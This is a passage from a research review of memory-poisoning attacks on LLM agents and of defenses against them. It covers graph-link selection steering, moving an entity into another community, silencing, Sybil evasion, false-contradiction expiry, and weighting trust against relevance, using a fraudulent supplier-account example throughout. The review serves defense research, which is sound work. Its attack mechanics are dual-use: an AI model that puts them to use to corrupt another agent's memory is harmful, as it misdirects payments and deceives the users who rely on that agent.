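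No system enforced revocation in every case. Graphiti marked the old fact as invalid but returned it by default. Zep also returned it but didn't expose the mark to the application, so developers couldn't filter it out. Mem0 withheld facts that carried an expiry date, but when it had to infer the change from ordinary text, it added the new fact without retiring the old one. Two systems returned both the old and new policies and ranked the old one first in every scenario. Agents using those two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

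The agents saw only the text of each fact, without its date or status, so they couldn't reliably tell which policy was current. Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks records as the agent reads them and withholds those marked as revoked or that conflict with their replacement. The guard can't help if the memory never recorded the change and the two texts don't clearly conflict.

Revoking a source also has to affect the summaries derived from it. When somebody revokes a source, MAP-Graph immediately updates the records that refer to it directly, and finds more distant descendants when it next calculates their trust. It blocked the action in all 450 tasks that involved revoked permission.

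### Where a source's own score comes from

All these methods pass on a score or label that somebody has to assign first. One option is to learn it from behavior. *SuperLocalMemory* updates an agent's trust t after each signal about its conduct:

new t = t + δ/(1 + 0.01n)

Here n is the number of earlier signals, and δ is positive for good behavior and negative for bad, with 0.01 for a consistent write and −0.02 for a contradictory one. Since each signal counts for less as n grows, a good record protects an agent that later starts misbehaving. After 100 good signals, with trust capped at 1, an agent can make about 84 contradictory writes before losing access, compared with about 40 for a new agent.

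The study's own test of such an agent used a different formula and a starting trust of 0.67. The agent behaved well for 100 operations, then wrote false content for 100 more, and its trust fell from 0.90 to 0.25. This drop would eventually block the agent, but trust did not yet affect how the system ranked records, so the false records it had already written would have kept their rankings.

Another option is to fix the trust score by origin. *MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026) gives unverified outsiders 0, verified outsiders and unverified insiders 0.5, and verified insiders 1. It quarantines everything from unverified outsiders, which stops the fraudster's first email but also an honest new supplier's. It detected all the outside attacks in its test, as that rule guarantees.

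MemSentry quarantines a message when its risk score reaches 0.70, but a message from a verified insider can score at most 0.60, because full trust removes two of the score's five parts. A suspicious message from an insider can therefore go to a human reviewer but never straight to quarantine. A fraudster who took over a finance employee's account would benefit from this.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, notes that a trust label based on the channel doesn't indicate whether a statement is true. In the memory system described there, writers may lower their own trust level but never raise it. A company could similarly use origin to set a maximum trust score, and let a source's track record on each subject move its score below that maximum. Sources with no track record would still need a starting score, which trust propagation could supply if it used only endorsements that the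 new source couldn't have created itself.

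## When a writer's links change which true records are selected

Origin labels and trust scores are used to judge the records an agent is about to use, but they can't help when those records are all genuine and the agent has received the wrong ones. In a graph memory, one writer can cause this by adding links that change how another writer's records rank. Fei and colleagues measured how often this happens, worked out the condition for it, and tested defenses, including one based on TrustRank.

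### Genuine records, wrong selection

Suppose the vendor file also holds a genuine record for a different supplier, Alder Print, with its own bank account. Somebody adds a single link to the memory, from the Alder Paper node to the Alder Print record. The link has no text, so the agent never reads it. But when a manager asks the agent to pay Alder Paper, the random walk crosses the link, and the Alder Print record may replace the record of account 4417 in the selection. Checking the author of each selected record would only show that they all came from the vendor file.

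In selection steering, a writer adds links to change which of other people's genuine records the agent sees. Fei and colleagues demonstrated it on HippoRAG 2 with an agent that recorded transfers in a simulated ledger. One task was to send money to the place where the hockey player Zdeno Chára's team is based. The right recipient was "Boston, Massachusetts", but after the attack the agent chose "Boston Bruins", which was also a genuine entry in its memory.

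The attack spoiled 4.4% of 499 transfers that the agent otherwise got right. It spoiled 3.1% of correct answers on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from two passages, and 19.8% on MuSiQue, whose questions can need longer chains of facts. On ten LOCOMO conversations, it spoiled between 8% and 40%.

MuSiQue is more exposed because the later facts in a chain often don't resemble the question, so their scores depend almost entirely on links. A record that closely matches the question gets its own restart weight in the walk, which links can't remove.

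### How much score a link has to capture

A new link changes the selection if it brings enough extra score to the record it points to. Let r(s) be the score of the query entity s before the attack, and L the total weight of its existing links. After somebody adds a link of weight W from s to a record, a walk that follows a link out of s takes the new one with probability W/(L + W). The walk continues with probability c, so the record captures about

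capture = c · r(s) · W/(L + W)

The record enters the selection if this exceeds the gap between its old score and the score of the last record selected:

capture > score of the last selected record − old score of the target record

This is the flip condition. In a worked example from Fei and colleagues, the capture is 0.00079 and the gap is 0.00076. Their ratio, calculated from the unrounded values, is 1.03, so the condition predicts that the record gets in by a small margin.

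A new link can easily carry enough score to cross such small gaps, even at a busy node. Suppose Alder Paper has a score of 0.3 and existing links with a total weight of 99. With c = 0.5, a new link of weight 1 carries 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0015, about twice the gap in the example.

The record can't capture more than c · r(s), because W/(L + W) stays below 1 however heavy the link is. A few selections are therefore safe from a link of any weight. On four graphs, the condition predicted that unlimited weight would change the selection for 84% to 97% of queries. At a weight of 120, the measured range was 88% to 98%.

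Fei and colleagues also tested the condition on a graph they had not used to develop it, built from 1,000 HotpotQA questions. Before running the attack, they finalized the predictions and computed a cryptographic hash of them so that any later changes would be detectable.

 

| Weight of the link | Predicted share of selections changed | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.2% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 61.3% | 63.8% |
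| 16 | 79.4% | 84.7% |
| 120 | 91.0% | 94.4% |

The ratio of capture to gap was higher for a query whose selection changed than for one whose selection didn't in about 99% of such pairs. The predictions are slightly low because the walk can return to the target record over the new link, which adds 4% to 20% to the capture. Most changes the condition missed had a ratio between 0.75 and 1.

The test covers 732 of the 1,000 questions. For 252 of the others, HippoRAG 2 matched no entity in the graph. When that happens, it ranks passages by their embeddings alone (Jiménez Gutiérrez et al.), so links have no effect.

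### Moving an entity into another community

Some memory systems instead group closely linked entities into communities, have a language model summarize each community, and show the agent the summary for the one that contains the query entity. Leiden, a common algorithm for this, looks for communities with more internal links than chance would produce. Extra links from Alder Paper to a community of unrelated printers could move Alder Paper into that community, and the agent would then read the wrong summary.

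Fei and colleagues calculate the threshold as the smallest number of links at which Leiden would do better by moving the entity to the other group or merging its whole group into that one. On a Graphiti graph with 440 target entities, one link moved 35% of them, two moved 91% and three moved 97%, all within two percentage points of the predictions.

An attacker can do this without direct access to the graph. In another test, the links came from ordinary conversation turns that Graphiti processed as usual. The entity changed groups in 45 of the 51 cases where the turns created enough links, and in none of the 69 where they didn't.

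### Defenses on a two-speaker memory

Fei and colleagues compared defenses on LOCOMO conversations, treating one speaker as the user and the other as the attacker. The table covers 665 questions on HippoRAG 2. The last two columns show how often the five selected records included a needed one when attacker links with a weight of 120 targeted either a wrong record or the entity the answer depended on.

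| Defense | Recall@5 without an attack | Needed record selected, wrong record targeted | Needed record selected, needed entity targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 50.5% | 48.4% |
| Delete the attack links, if somebody has identified them all | 39.5% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| Cap a writer's share of link weight at 25% | 37.5% | 50.7% | 58.2% |
| TrustRank-style restart | 21.2% | 26.6% | 25.4% |
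| Own-records rule | 39.6% | 58.8% | 58.8% |

Deleting exactly the attack links undoes the attack, but a real operator rarely knows which links those are. The cap worked against one attack and had almost no effect on the other, probably because even a small share of a query entity's score can exceed a score gap of less than 0.001.

Another defense, the provenance gate, leaves suspect links in place but drops every selected record within a set number of steps (the radius) of a suspect link. At radius 2, the gate reduced accuracy more than the attack did. The agent answered 30.3% of questions correctly on the clean memory, 27.8% under attack with no defense, and 12.5% under attack with the gate.

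This happens because the attacker's link starts at the query entity, and the records that answer the question are usually close to it too. In the supplier example, a suspect link at Alder Paper would make the gate discard the vendor file's record of account 4417. The gate also failed on Graphiti. With six attack links and no defense, the agent saw the group containing the needed entity for 51.3% of questions. The gate cut this to 27.3% at radius 1 and 7.8% at radius 2.

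Removing all of the other speaker's links is safer, but it reduced correct answers from 30.3% to 26.5% when there was no attack, because many of those links led to useful records.

### Why the TrustRank-style restart failed

The TrustRank-style defense moved only half of the restart weight to nodes the user had written, but recall@5 on the clean memory still nearly halved.

HippoRAG 2 puts its restart weights on the phrases and passages that match the question. The user's own nodes are the same for every question, so half of the score measured closeness to everything the user had ever written, even though many of the answers were in the other speaker's records.

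The restart didn't stop the attack either, because it changes where the walk starts but not which links it can follow. Personalized PageRank scores are linear in the restart weights, so moving half of the weight halves the part of each score that comes from the question. Within that part, the capture and the gap are both halved, so their ratio stays the same. The other half of the score may widen or narrow the gap, but that effect doesn't depend on the question. In the experiment, raising the weight of links to a wrong entity from 4 to 120 still reduced how often the needed record was selected, from 31.1% to 28.9%.

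This is good evidence against using trust seeds as the starting points for retrieval. It is much weaker evidence about whether TrustRank can score the truth of relations. Every record in the test was authentic, so there were no false claims for a trust score to rank lower. The seeds were nodes that the user had written, and nobody had checked them as the reviewer checked sites for TrustRank. The test also measured whether the selector found the needed records, and a true record doesn't help with that if it is irrelevant.

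Gyöngyi and colleagues also had a different use in mind for TrustRank. They proposed it to pick out pages for experts to examine, or as a correction when a search engine ranks its results. In both cases, something other than TrustRank decides which pages are relevant. A fair test for agent memory, which Fei and colleagues didn't set out to run, would put accounts 4417 and 9902 in the same graph, start trust from a checked vendor file, and measure how often the true account scored higher.

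### The own-records rule

The defense that worked best lets writers affect the ranking of their own records but not the paths between other people's records. When a user asks a question, a link from another writer counts only if that writer wrote the record at one end of it. An outsider's email can still link to Alder Paper, so the agent can find the email. The outsider's link from Alder Paper to the Alder Print record doesn't count, because the outsider wrote neither.

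Even when links are filtered, an attacker can steer the selection by writing passages that resemble the question. The rule therefore also keeps any restart weight that another writer's record gets through similarity on that record, instead of letting it spread to the record's neighbors. It sets the restart weights on entities using only the user's own passages, so other writers can't change them.

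Fei and colleagues added the parts one at a time and tested each addition against an attacker who wrote only text. The table shows how often, over 200 HotpotQA queries, the selection changed without including any of the attacker's records.

| Parts in use | 1 passage per query entity | 5 passages | 20 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 32.0% | 26.5% |
| Link filter | 26.5% | 51.5% | 62.0% |
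| Link filter, and similarity weight stays on its record | 4.0% | 13.5% | 24.5% |
| All three | 2.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% |

With five or more passages, the link filter alone made matters worse than no defense.

On the LOCOMO conversations, the full rule had no measurable effect on recall@5. The estimate was a gain of 0.1 percentage points, and the confidence interval rules out a loss of more than about one point. Recall stays about the same because the other speaker's passages keep their links to the entities they mention, so the walk can still reach them. Results were the same when the researchers split the other speaker's sessions among several writers.

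The rule has greater drawbacks in Graphiti, where a fact is itself a link between two entities. Neither entity is a record by the fact's writer, so the rule leaves the fact out when it groups entities. On a clean memory, the rule lowered the share of questions for which the agent saw the right group from 84.5% to 71.0%. Under attack, the share was 71.0% with the rule and 51.3% with no defense. Each user also needs a separate set of groups, and summarizing the new groups took about 46 calls to a language model per user.

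The rule doesn't test whether a record is true, so the agent may still read the fraudster's email about account 9902 if it is relevant. But the attacker now has to get their own record into the selection, where an origin label or trust score can count against it.

### What the rule guarantees

Fei and colleagues prove a limit on how far a writer can shift the scores of everyone else's records. Let a be the score that reaches the writer's records through links before the writer's changes, and a′ the score that reaches them afterward. If the restart weights stay the same, then

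score moved among other records ≤ (a + a′)/(1 − c)

To see why, imagine one walk on the old graph and one on the new, taking the same steps for as long as they can. Under the rule, every link the writer changed touches one of the writer's records, so the walks can separate only once one reaches such a record. A walk that reaches one restarts with probability 1 − c before taking another step, so at most a/(1 − c) of walks on the old graph ever reach one, and at most a′/(1 − c) on the new graph.

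At c = 0.5, a writer whose records receive 0.001 before and 0.002 after can move at most 0.006. That is several times the 0.00076 gap in the earlier example, so the limit doesn't rule out every change in the selection. The attacks tried against the rule typically moved about 5% of the limit, and never much more than 10%.

They also prove that the rule can't be relaxed to count more links. If it also counted a writer's link from a query entity to somebody else's record, that link would raise the record's score even if the writer had no records. But under the limit, a writer with no records can have no effect.

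### Silencing by many small records

An attacker can still use their own records to draw score away from a needed record. Silencing occurs when the needed record drops out of the selection and none of the attacker's records get in, so a check on the selected records finds nothing.

An attacker needs many records to do this unnoticed. With 5 or 20 records, the attacker's records appeared in nearly nine in ten of the selections that lost the needed record, and removing them restored it in all but 0.9% of queries. With more records, each one gets less score and is less likely to be selected, but together they still draw the walk's score away from other records. When the attacker linked each record to every query entity, unnoticed losses rose from 0.7% of queries with 80 records to 2.4% with 1,280. Choosing the best of 20 arrangements for each query raised this only to 2.6%.

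Limiting how many records a new writer can add would make silencing harder. It would also help if a payment agent stopped and checked the vendor file whenever an account record was missing, because silencing can hide account 4417 but can't alter the file.

### One identity per writer

The rule depends on knowing who wrote each record and link, and it assumes that each writer has one identity. A fraudster who takes over the finance department's account would count as the owner of the vendor file's records and could link them to anything.

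The rule treats HippoRAG 2's links between similar names as the system's own unless only one writer's records mention one of the names. This exception catches a writer who invents a name resembling two others in order to connect them. In tests, such a bridge formed for 29 of 200 targets but never changed a selection unnoticed. An attacker with two accounts (Sybil identities) could avoid the exception by mentioning the invented name from both, because the rule would then count the links as the system's own. Extra accounts would also get around any limit on records per writer.

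Laundering also obscures who owns a claim. If the payment agent summarizes an outsider's email and the memory lists the agent as the author, the outsider's claims get whatever freedom the rule gives the agent. The rule therefore needs origin labels too.

### Which selectors are exposed

A selector is exposed if links alone can decide which records it considers or how many of them make the cut. Fei and colleagues tested several that developers can use today:

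| Selector | What extra links or relations did |
|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2, default models | Changed 23% of selections at a weight of 1 and 92% at a weight of 120 |
| Communities in Graphiti and GraphRAG | Moved entities into other groups |
| GraphRAG's local search | Raised a passage's rank, which depends on a count of relations |
| Mem0's older graph memory | Pushed needed relations out once an entity had more than 100 |
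| Graphiti's default search | Changed nothing for any of 135 facts |
| Passage selection in LightRAG, another document-graph system | Changed nothing in 36 attempts with relations that named no source |

Mem0's older design collected up to 100 relations around an entity, then picked the five best keyword matches. When an entity stayed below that cap, extra relations never pushed out a needed one unnoticed. When an entity exceeded the cap, adding 20 relations removed the needed one from the collected set in 9.1% of queries, and adding 100 removed it in half. Busy suppliers would be the first to reach the cap.

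Graphiti's default search is safe because it combines rankings by meaning and by keywords, neither of which uses links. Graphiti can also rank facts by their distance from a chosen node, which does use links. In one experiment, attack links reordered the results for three of eight queries but removed none of the 28 needed facts, because the text search had already fixed the list of candidates. How heavily a selector relies on links is therefore a poor guide to how exposed it is.

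Developers can still switch on riskier options. Zep's *Searching the Graph*, the documentation for the hosted service built on Graphiti, describes an optional search that follows links outward from given nodes. This could let an attacker's links bring in new candidates. Another option ranks facts by how often messages mention them. The hosted service now counts only messages that the application lists, and rejects requests without a list. An attacker's repetitions therefore matter only if the application lists the attacker's messages.

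### Harm measured in Graphiti

Fei and colleagues attacked the open-source version of Graphiti, which had no such restriction in their tests. The attacker resubmitted facts already in memory, which made those facts look more important than the ones the user needed. The agent then got 70% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. With a second language model as the reader, it got 72% wrong. Harmless writes didn't make any of the second model's correct answers wrong, and with the own-records rule only one was wrong.

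They also ran A-MemGuard, a published defense that audits records and checks whether they agree with one another, on 42 of the spoiled cases. It prevented none of them. On the clean versions of the same cases, it turned nine correct answers into wrong ones by discarding the needed record as an outlier.

A second attack exploited how Graphiti handles contradictions. The attacker contradicted a true fact in conversation, and 64% of the previously correct answers became wrong. In a separate run of 187 such statements, Graphiti marked the true fact as expired in 155 cases. In 83% of those cases, the true fact then dropped out of the top ten results of a search limited to valid facts.

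One remedy, based on the own-records idea, is to let a fact expire only when the user or the fact's own writer contradicts it. This rule kept the true fact valid and in the top ten in 153 of the 155 cases. It would prevent an outsider's email from expiring the record of account 4417, but a bank's genuine warning that the account had closed would also have no effect unless the finance department repeated it in its own name.

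## Using a trust score when memories are ranked

Even if every trust score were correct, the selector would still need a way to combine trust with relevance. The vendor file's entry for Alder Paper's opening hours is trustworthy but irrelevant to paying an invoice, while a fraudulent email about account 9902 closely matches the request. The own-records rule does not solve this problem. In tests, trust has been weighted too lightly to stop false records, or so heavily that useful ones were excluded.

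### Plain false statements

Karunanidhi measured both failures on Aegis, an open-source memory system, using LongMemEval, a benchmark where the answer to each question is somewhere in about 50 chat sessions. For 120 of the questions, a language model invented a false answer and wrote three short chat exchanges that stated it in the question's wording. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists and the false exchanges gave the number as 15. The 360 false records made up about 1.2% of the memory. They contained no instructions, and the model wrote them in a single pass without checking how well they ranked.

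Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. A false record ranked first for every question, and false records filled three of the 15 places (20%) in each selection, so essentially all the planted records were selected.

Aegis also screens content for malformed input, leaked passwords and injected instructions before storing it. At its strongest setting, the screening caught 83% of the attacks in a benchmark of instructions hidden in tool results, but it rejected none of the 360 false statements. A filter can't detect from the text alone that a statement like "You have 15 playlists" is false.

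Karunanidhi works at the company that makes Aegis. The findings are mostly unfavorable to Aegis, so they don't look like advertising, but they come from one memory system with one embedding model and one question-answering model.

### Why the trust weight had no effect

Aegis ranks records by a weighted sum:

score = w_s · similarity + w_t · trust + other terms

The other terms include a record's age and how useful it has been. Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for content from untrusted channels, such as web pages and tools. In this test, the true records had a trust of 0.7 and the false ones 0.

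If the other terms are equal, the true record ranks higher when

w_s · s(true) + 0.7 · w_t > w_s · s(false)

where s is the record's similarity to the question. Rearranging gives

s(false) − s(true) < 0.7 · w_t / w_s

Aegis shipped with a similarity weight of w_s = 0.60 and a trust weight of w_t = 0.15, so trust could make up for a difference in similarity of at most 0.7 × 0.15/0.60 = 0.175. The false statements led by 0.32 in similarity because they reused the question's wording. Accuracy was 0.317 with the trust weight and 0.300 without it, a difference well within what chance could produce.

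Karunanidhi then changed the weights to w_s = 0.45 and w_t = 0.35, which raised the limit to 0.544. False records ranked first for 2% of questions but still filled 8.8% of the places. Accuracy rose to 0.475.

### Why a heavier weight hides useful records

With the heavier weight, an untrusted record scores 0.245 less than an equally similar record from the user, which is more than half of the 0.45 that similarity can contribute. If the other terms are equal, a record from the user with a similarity of at least 0.46 outranks even a perfect match from an untrusted channel.

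In the first test, only the false statements had the untrusted label, so hiding untrusted content did no harm. Two more test memories, called corpus M and corpus N, removed that advantage:

| Test memory | What was untrusted | Accuracy without trust weight | Accuracy with heavier weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus M | The false statements, plus many harmless records that no answer depended on | 0.317 | 0.700 |
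| Corpus N | The records containing the answers, with no false statements present | 0.858 | 0.0417 |

The heavier weight on trust still helped in corpus M, even though about 94% of the untrusted records were harmless. But the 0.700 result is probably too favorable, because every answer was in a trusted record and hiding the untrusted ones also removed distractions.

In corpus N, the heavier weight hid the answer to every question. The agent usually said it didn't know, which is safer than giving a false answer. But an attacker who got a genuine source labeled untrusted could make its contents impossible to find. Few real memories would be as extreme as corpus N. Karunanidhi estimates that if 10% of the evidence were untrusted, the agent would lose about 10% of its answers. A payment agent could easily be in that position, since suppliers' genuine emails arrive through the same channel as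 the fraudster's.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work, because an attacker's wording can raise similarity by about as much as similarity varies among ordinary records. This is plausible, but the experiments tried only two settings. Weights of 0.50 and 0.25, for example, would give a limit of 0.35, just above the false statements' lead. Some untrusted answers might survive at that setting, since they need to reach only the top 15. An attacker who tuned the wording might also get past the limit.

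### Four ways to combine trust and relevance

Suppose a manager asks the agent to pay Alder Paper's June invoice, and the agent can read three records. It needs the account number and a genuine email in which Alder Paper corrects the amount. The memory contains these candidates:

| Record | Relevance | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor file: account 4417 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Vendor file: delivery address | 0.45 | 1 |
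| Contract: payment terms | 0.40 | 1 |
| Genuine email: corrected amount | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| Three fraudulent emails: account 9902 | 0.87 each | 0.2 |

The selector could add trust to relevance, multiply the two, drop records below a trust threshold, or rank by relevance but limit the number of untrusted records. The results are as follows, with Aegis's two pairs of weights for addition:

| Method | Selected before the fraudulent emails arrive | Selected afterward |
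|---|---|---|
| Relevance alone | Corrected amount, account 4417, address | Account 9902 three times |
| Add trust, light weight | Corrected amount, account 4417, address | Account 9902 three times |
| Add trust, heavy weight | Account 4417, address, terms | Account 4417, address, terms |
| Multiply by trust | Account 4417, address, terms | Account 4417, address, terms |
| Require trust of at least 0.5 | Account 4417, address, terms | Account 4417, address, terms |
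| Allow one untrusted record | Corrected amount, account 4417, address | Account 9902, account 4417, address |

The heavy weight, multiplication and the threshold all keep the fraudulent emails out, but the agent then pays the wrong amount even when nobody is attacking. The limit on untrusted records keeps the true account among the retrieved records with or without an attack, but during an attack a fraudulent email takes the only untrusted slot and pushes out the correction. Allowing two untrusted records wouldn't help, because another fraudulent email would take the second slot.

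Karunanidhi recommends such a limit but hasn't built or tested one. The other three methods have some experimental evidence behind them.

MAP-Graph multiplies similarity by path trust. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler version on ten language models. It multiplied relevance by 1.0 for the original context, 0.9 for summaries, 0.7 for user input, 0.4 for tool results and 0.3 for messages from other agents. The agent then read the top three records. The table shows how often it gave the response the attacker wanted.

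| Type of attack | No defense | Relevance multiplied by source trust |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful record | 45% | 44% |
| Several records that do harm only together | 52% | 17% |
| A record that takes effect only in a later situation | 77% | 72% |

The method works well against attacks that need several records because it has to push only one of them out of the top three. A single false record probably stays in the top three when few trusted records match the request. Accuracy without an attack barely changed, from 94.4% to 94.0%, but the test couldn't show whether the method pushes out useful tool results or user updates, because the clean memories contained only the original context and summaries of it.

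Some software uses a strict cutoff. OpenClaw, the agent that stored few plausible false facts in MPBench, labels each memory by origin and drops untrusted material before consolidating memories. This happens before ranking, so later questions can't retrieve the dropped material from the consolidated memory. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) cites a test by Cerruti and colleagues in which filtering records by source reduced unauthorized actions but also cut legitimate ones from 93% to 53%.

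Propagated trust scores can fall whenever somebody adds trust seeds. If all the scores halved, multiplying relevance by trust would still give the same ranking, but a fixed weight or threshold would have a different effect. Multiplication is therefore the easiest of these methods to use with propagated scores. Its drawback is that a record with zero trust, such as one from an honest newcomer, can never outrank a relevant record with some trust.

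The agent may also make better choices if it can see where each record came from. Motwani gave six language models back-office tasks such as paying invoices, with a trust label on each memory. In all 990 cases where a model had both a trusted and an untrusted record in view and used one of them, it used the trusted one. This supports combining visible labels with a limit on untrusted records. The limit would keep account 4417 in view, and the label would give the model a reason to choose it. However, the planted texts were simple and contained nothing meant to discredit the trusted record.

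Labels were much less reliable when the model had only untrusted records. Three models never acted on those records, but Llama 4 Maverick did in 347 of 349 cases. The software itself should therefore require confirmation for payments.

### Consensus among memories

Some defenses look for disagreement between records instead of scoring their sources. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrieves several memories and has a language model reason from each one separately. The system compares the chains of reasoning and discards any memory whose chain differs too much from the rest. It also stores the rejected reasoning as a "lesson". If the agent later proposes a plan that resembles a lesson, the system makes the agent revise it.

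Wei and colleagues tested this using the AgentPoison attack on an agent that answers questions from health records. DPR and REALM are methods of retrieving memories.

| Model and retrieval method | Attack success without defense | Attack success with A-MemGuard | Accuracy on ordinary questions without defense | Accuracy on ordinary questions with A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% | 36% | 83% | 71% |
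| Llama 8B, DPR | 100% | 36% | 63% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% | 13% | 77% | 75% |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 100% | 6% | 49% | 39% |

The defense clearly makes attacks less successful, but two of the four setups lost about ten points or more of ordinary accuracy. It worked less well on a general question-answering task, where attack success in one setup fell only from 48% to 43%.

Consensus works only if most of the retrieved memories have not been poisoned, which Wei and colleagues assume. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that defeats the method by adding consistent false entries until they become the consensus. In the Alder Paper example, three fraudulent emails would outweigh one vendor file.

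The method also works poorly when memory holds few records on a subject. A single record can't be checked against others, so the adapted version in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check in that case. When conflicting accounts have only one record each, none has a majority.

Checking a memory against what the model learned in training avoids the need for a majority. In *SMSR* (2026), a defense compared the model's answers with and without memory, and used the answer without memory when they differed. Only 3.8% of attacks succeeded. But the questions were about a company's internal policies, which the model couldn't have learned in training. The same check would probably reject a supplier's correct bank account for the same reason.

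Independent tests also suggest that harmless records often look like outliers. In *MAFIA* (2026), A-MemGuard's checker flagged 41% to 48% of the harmless records the agent retrieved.

The step-by-step checks of Noughabi and colleagues may do better on questions that combine several facts, since a false relation may conflict with an intermediate one. But paying Alder Paper depends on a single relation, so there is no intermediate one for it to conflict with.

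### Legitimate memories as a defense

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) studied whether true records already in memory can protect an agent. The attacker used MINJA to make a health-records agent look up the wrong patient. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when memory was empty and about 6% of the time when it held six legitimate records, two of them about the patient. On a Llama model, the rate fell from 53% to zero.

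The true records helped because they outranked the false ones. The agent compared questions with stored text character by character, and the false records contained a second patient number that made them a worse match. When the agent read ten records instead of three, more false ones got in, and the attack's success rate on GPT-4o-mini rose from 6% to 38%. With A-MemGuard, by contrast, raising the number of records from two to eight cut attack success from 42% to 4% in one setup, because the additional true records strengthened the consensus.

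Existing memories seem to help against an attack only if they match the question at least as well as the attacker's text. In the LongMemEval tests, each question had a history of about 250 exchanges, including the true answer, yet three false exchanges still ranked highest. This casts doubt on Sunil and colleagues' expectation that real health systems will be very hard to attack because they hold millions of records.

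Sunil and colleagues also tried storing only records with a high enough trust score. The score came from checks on the content, such as whether the agent's code was safe and relevant, rather than from the record's source. The checks included comparing the agent's answers with the correct answers, which a working system wouldn't have. With GPT-4o-mini, the highest score was 0.4, and the system rejected all 23 candidate records. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 of 151 records, and 54 of those were poisoned. All 82 had a perfect score of 1.0, so a later trust threshold wouldn't have removed any of the poisoned ones.

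Gao and colleagues got better results with adapted versions of both defenses from that study. Filtering memories reduced the rate of responses the attacker intended from 63% to 27%, and screening inputs reduced it to 31%. They tuned the thresholds to keep about 85% of harmless records, which may explain some of the difference between the studies.

### What attack success leaves out

Most studies report attack success, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. An agent that remembers nothing would score very well on this measure. Gao and colleagues tested this by rejecting every memory update. The agent gave the attacker's response only 3.7% of the time, but it was right only 2.2% of the time when a task depended on a legitimate update. The empty memory that GPT-4o-mini produced in the health-records study has the same problem.

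Attack success can also understate the damage, because false records may push out the evidence without persuading the agent of anything. Karunanidhi therefore reports the share of its original accuracy that a memory keeps under attack:

utility retained = accuracy under attack / accuracy without an attack

Without a defense, this ratio was 0.300/0.850, or 35%. The heavier trust weight raised it to 56%. But the ratio wouldn't have revealed the failure in corpus N, which involved no attack. Detecting that failure requires a separate comparison of results on a clean memory with and without the defense.

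The clean memory also has to include useful information from outside. Motwani gave a simulated assistant some genuine supplier details in documents. The software let the assistant act on a detail only after the user had confirmed or supplied it. With no attacker present, every model completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, down from between 89% and 100%. Each outside detail required one exchange with the user, and the assistant then remembered it as the user's own statement. The number of these exchanges therefore depends on how many outside facts the agent uses, not on how many payments it makes.

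A model can look secure in such a test because it saves very little. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest attack success rate without a defense, at 2%, but it saved only three of eight genuine payout accounts that arrived in documents, and GPT-6 Luna saved none.

Withheld records may not show up in overall accuracy either. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested a filter that used a language model to judge each retrieved memory in ordinary conversations without an attack. The filter withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions, yet accuracy didn't measurably change. A reviewer found a good reason for only two of 50 sampled removals. In these conversations, the agent could often answer without the missing memory, but it couldn't pay Alder Paper without the account number.

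Whether to withhold a record can also depend on the question. An agent shouldn't use an old bank account for today's payment, but an auditor may need that account's record to trace a payment from last year. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) judges each record against the question, the user, the purpose and the time. Under its evaluation, a method can't appear safer just by withholding useful material.
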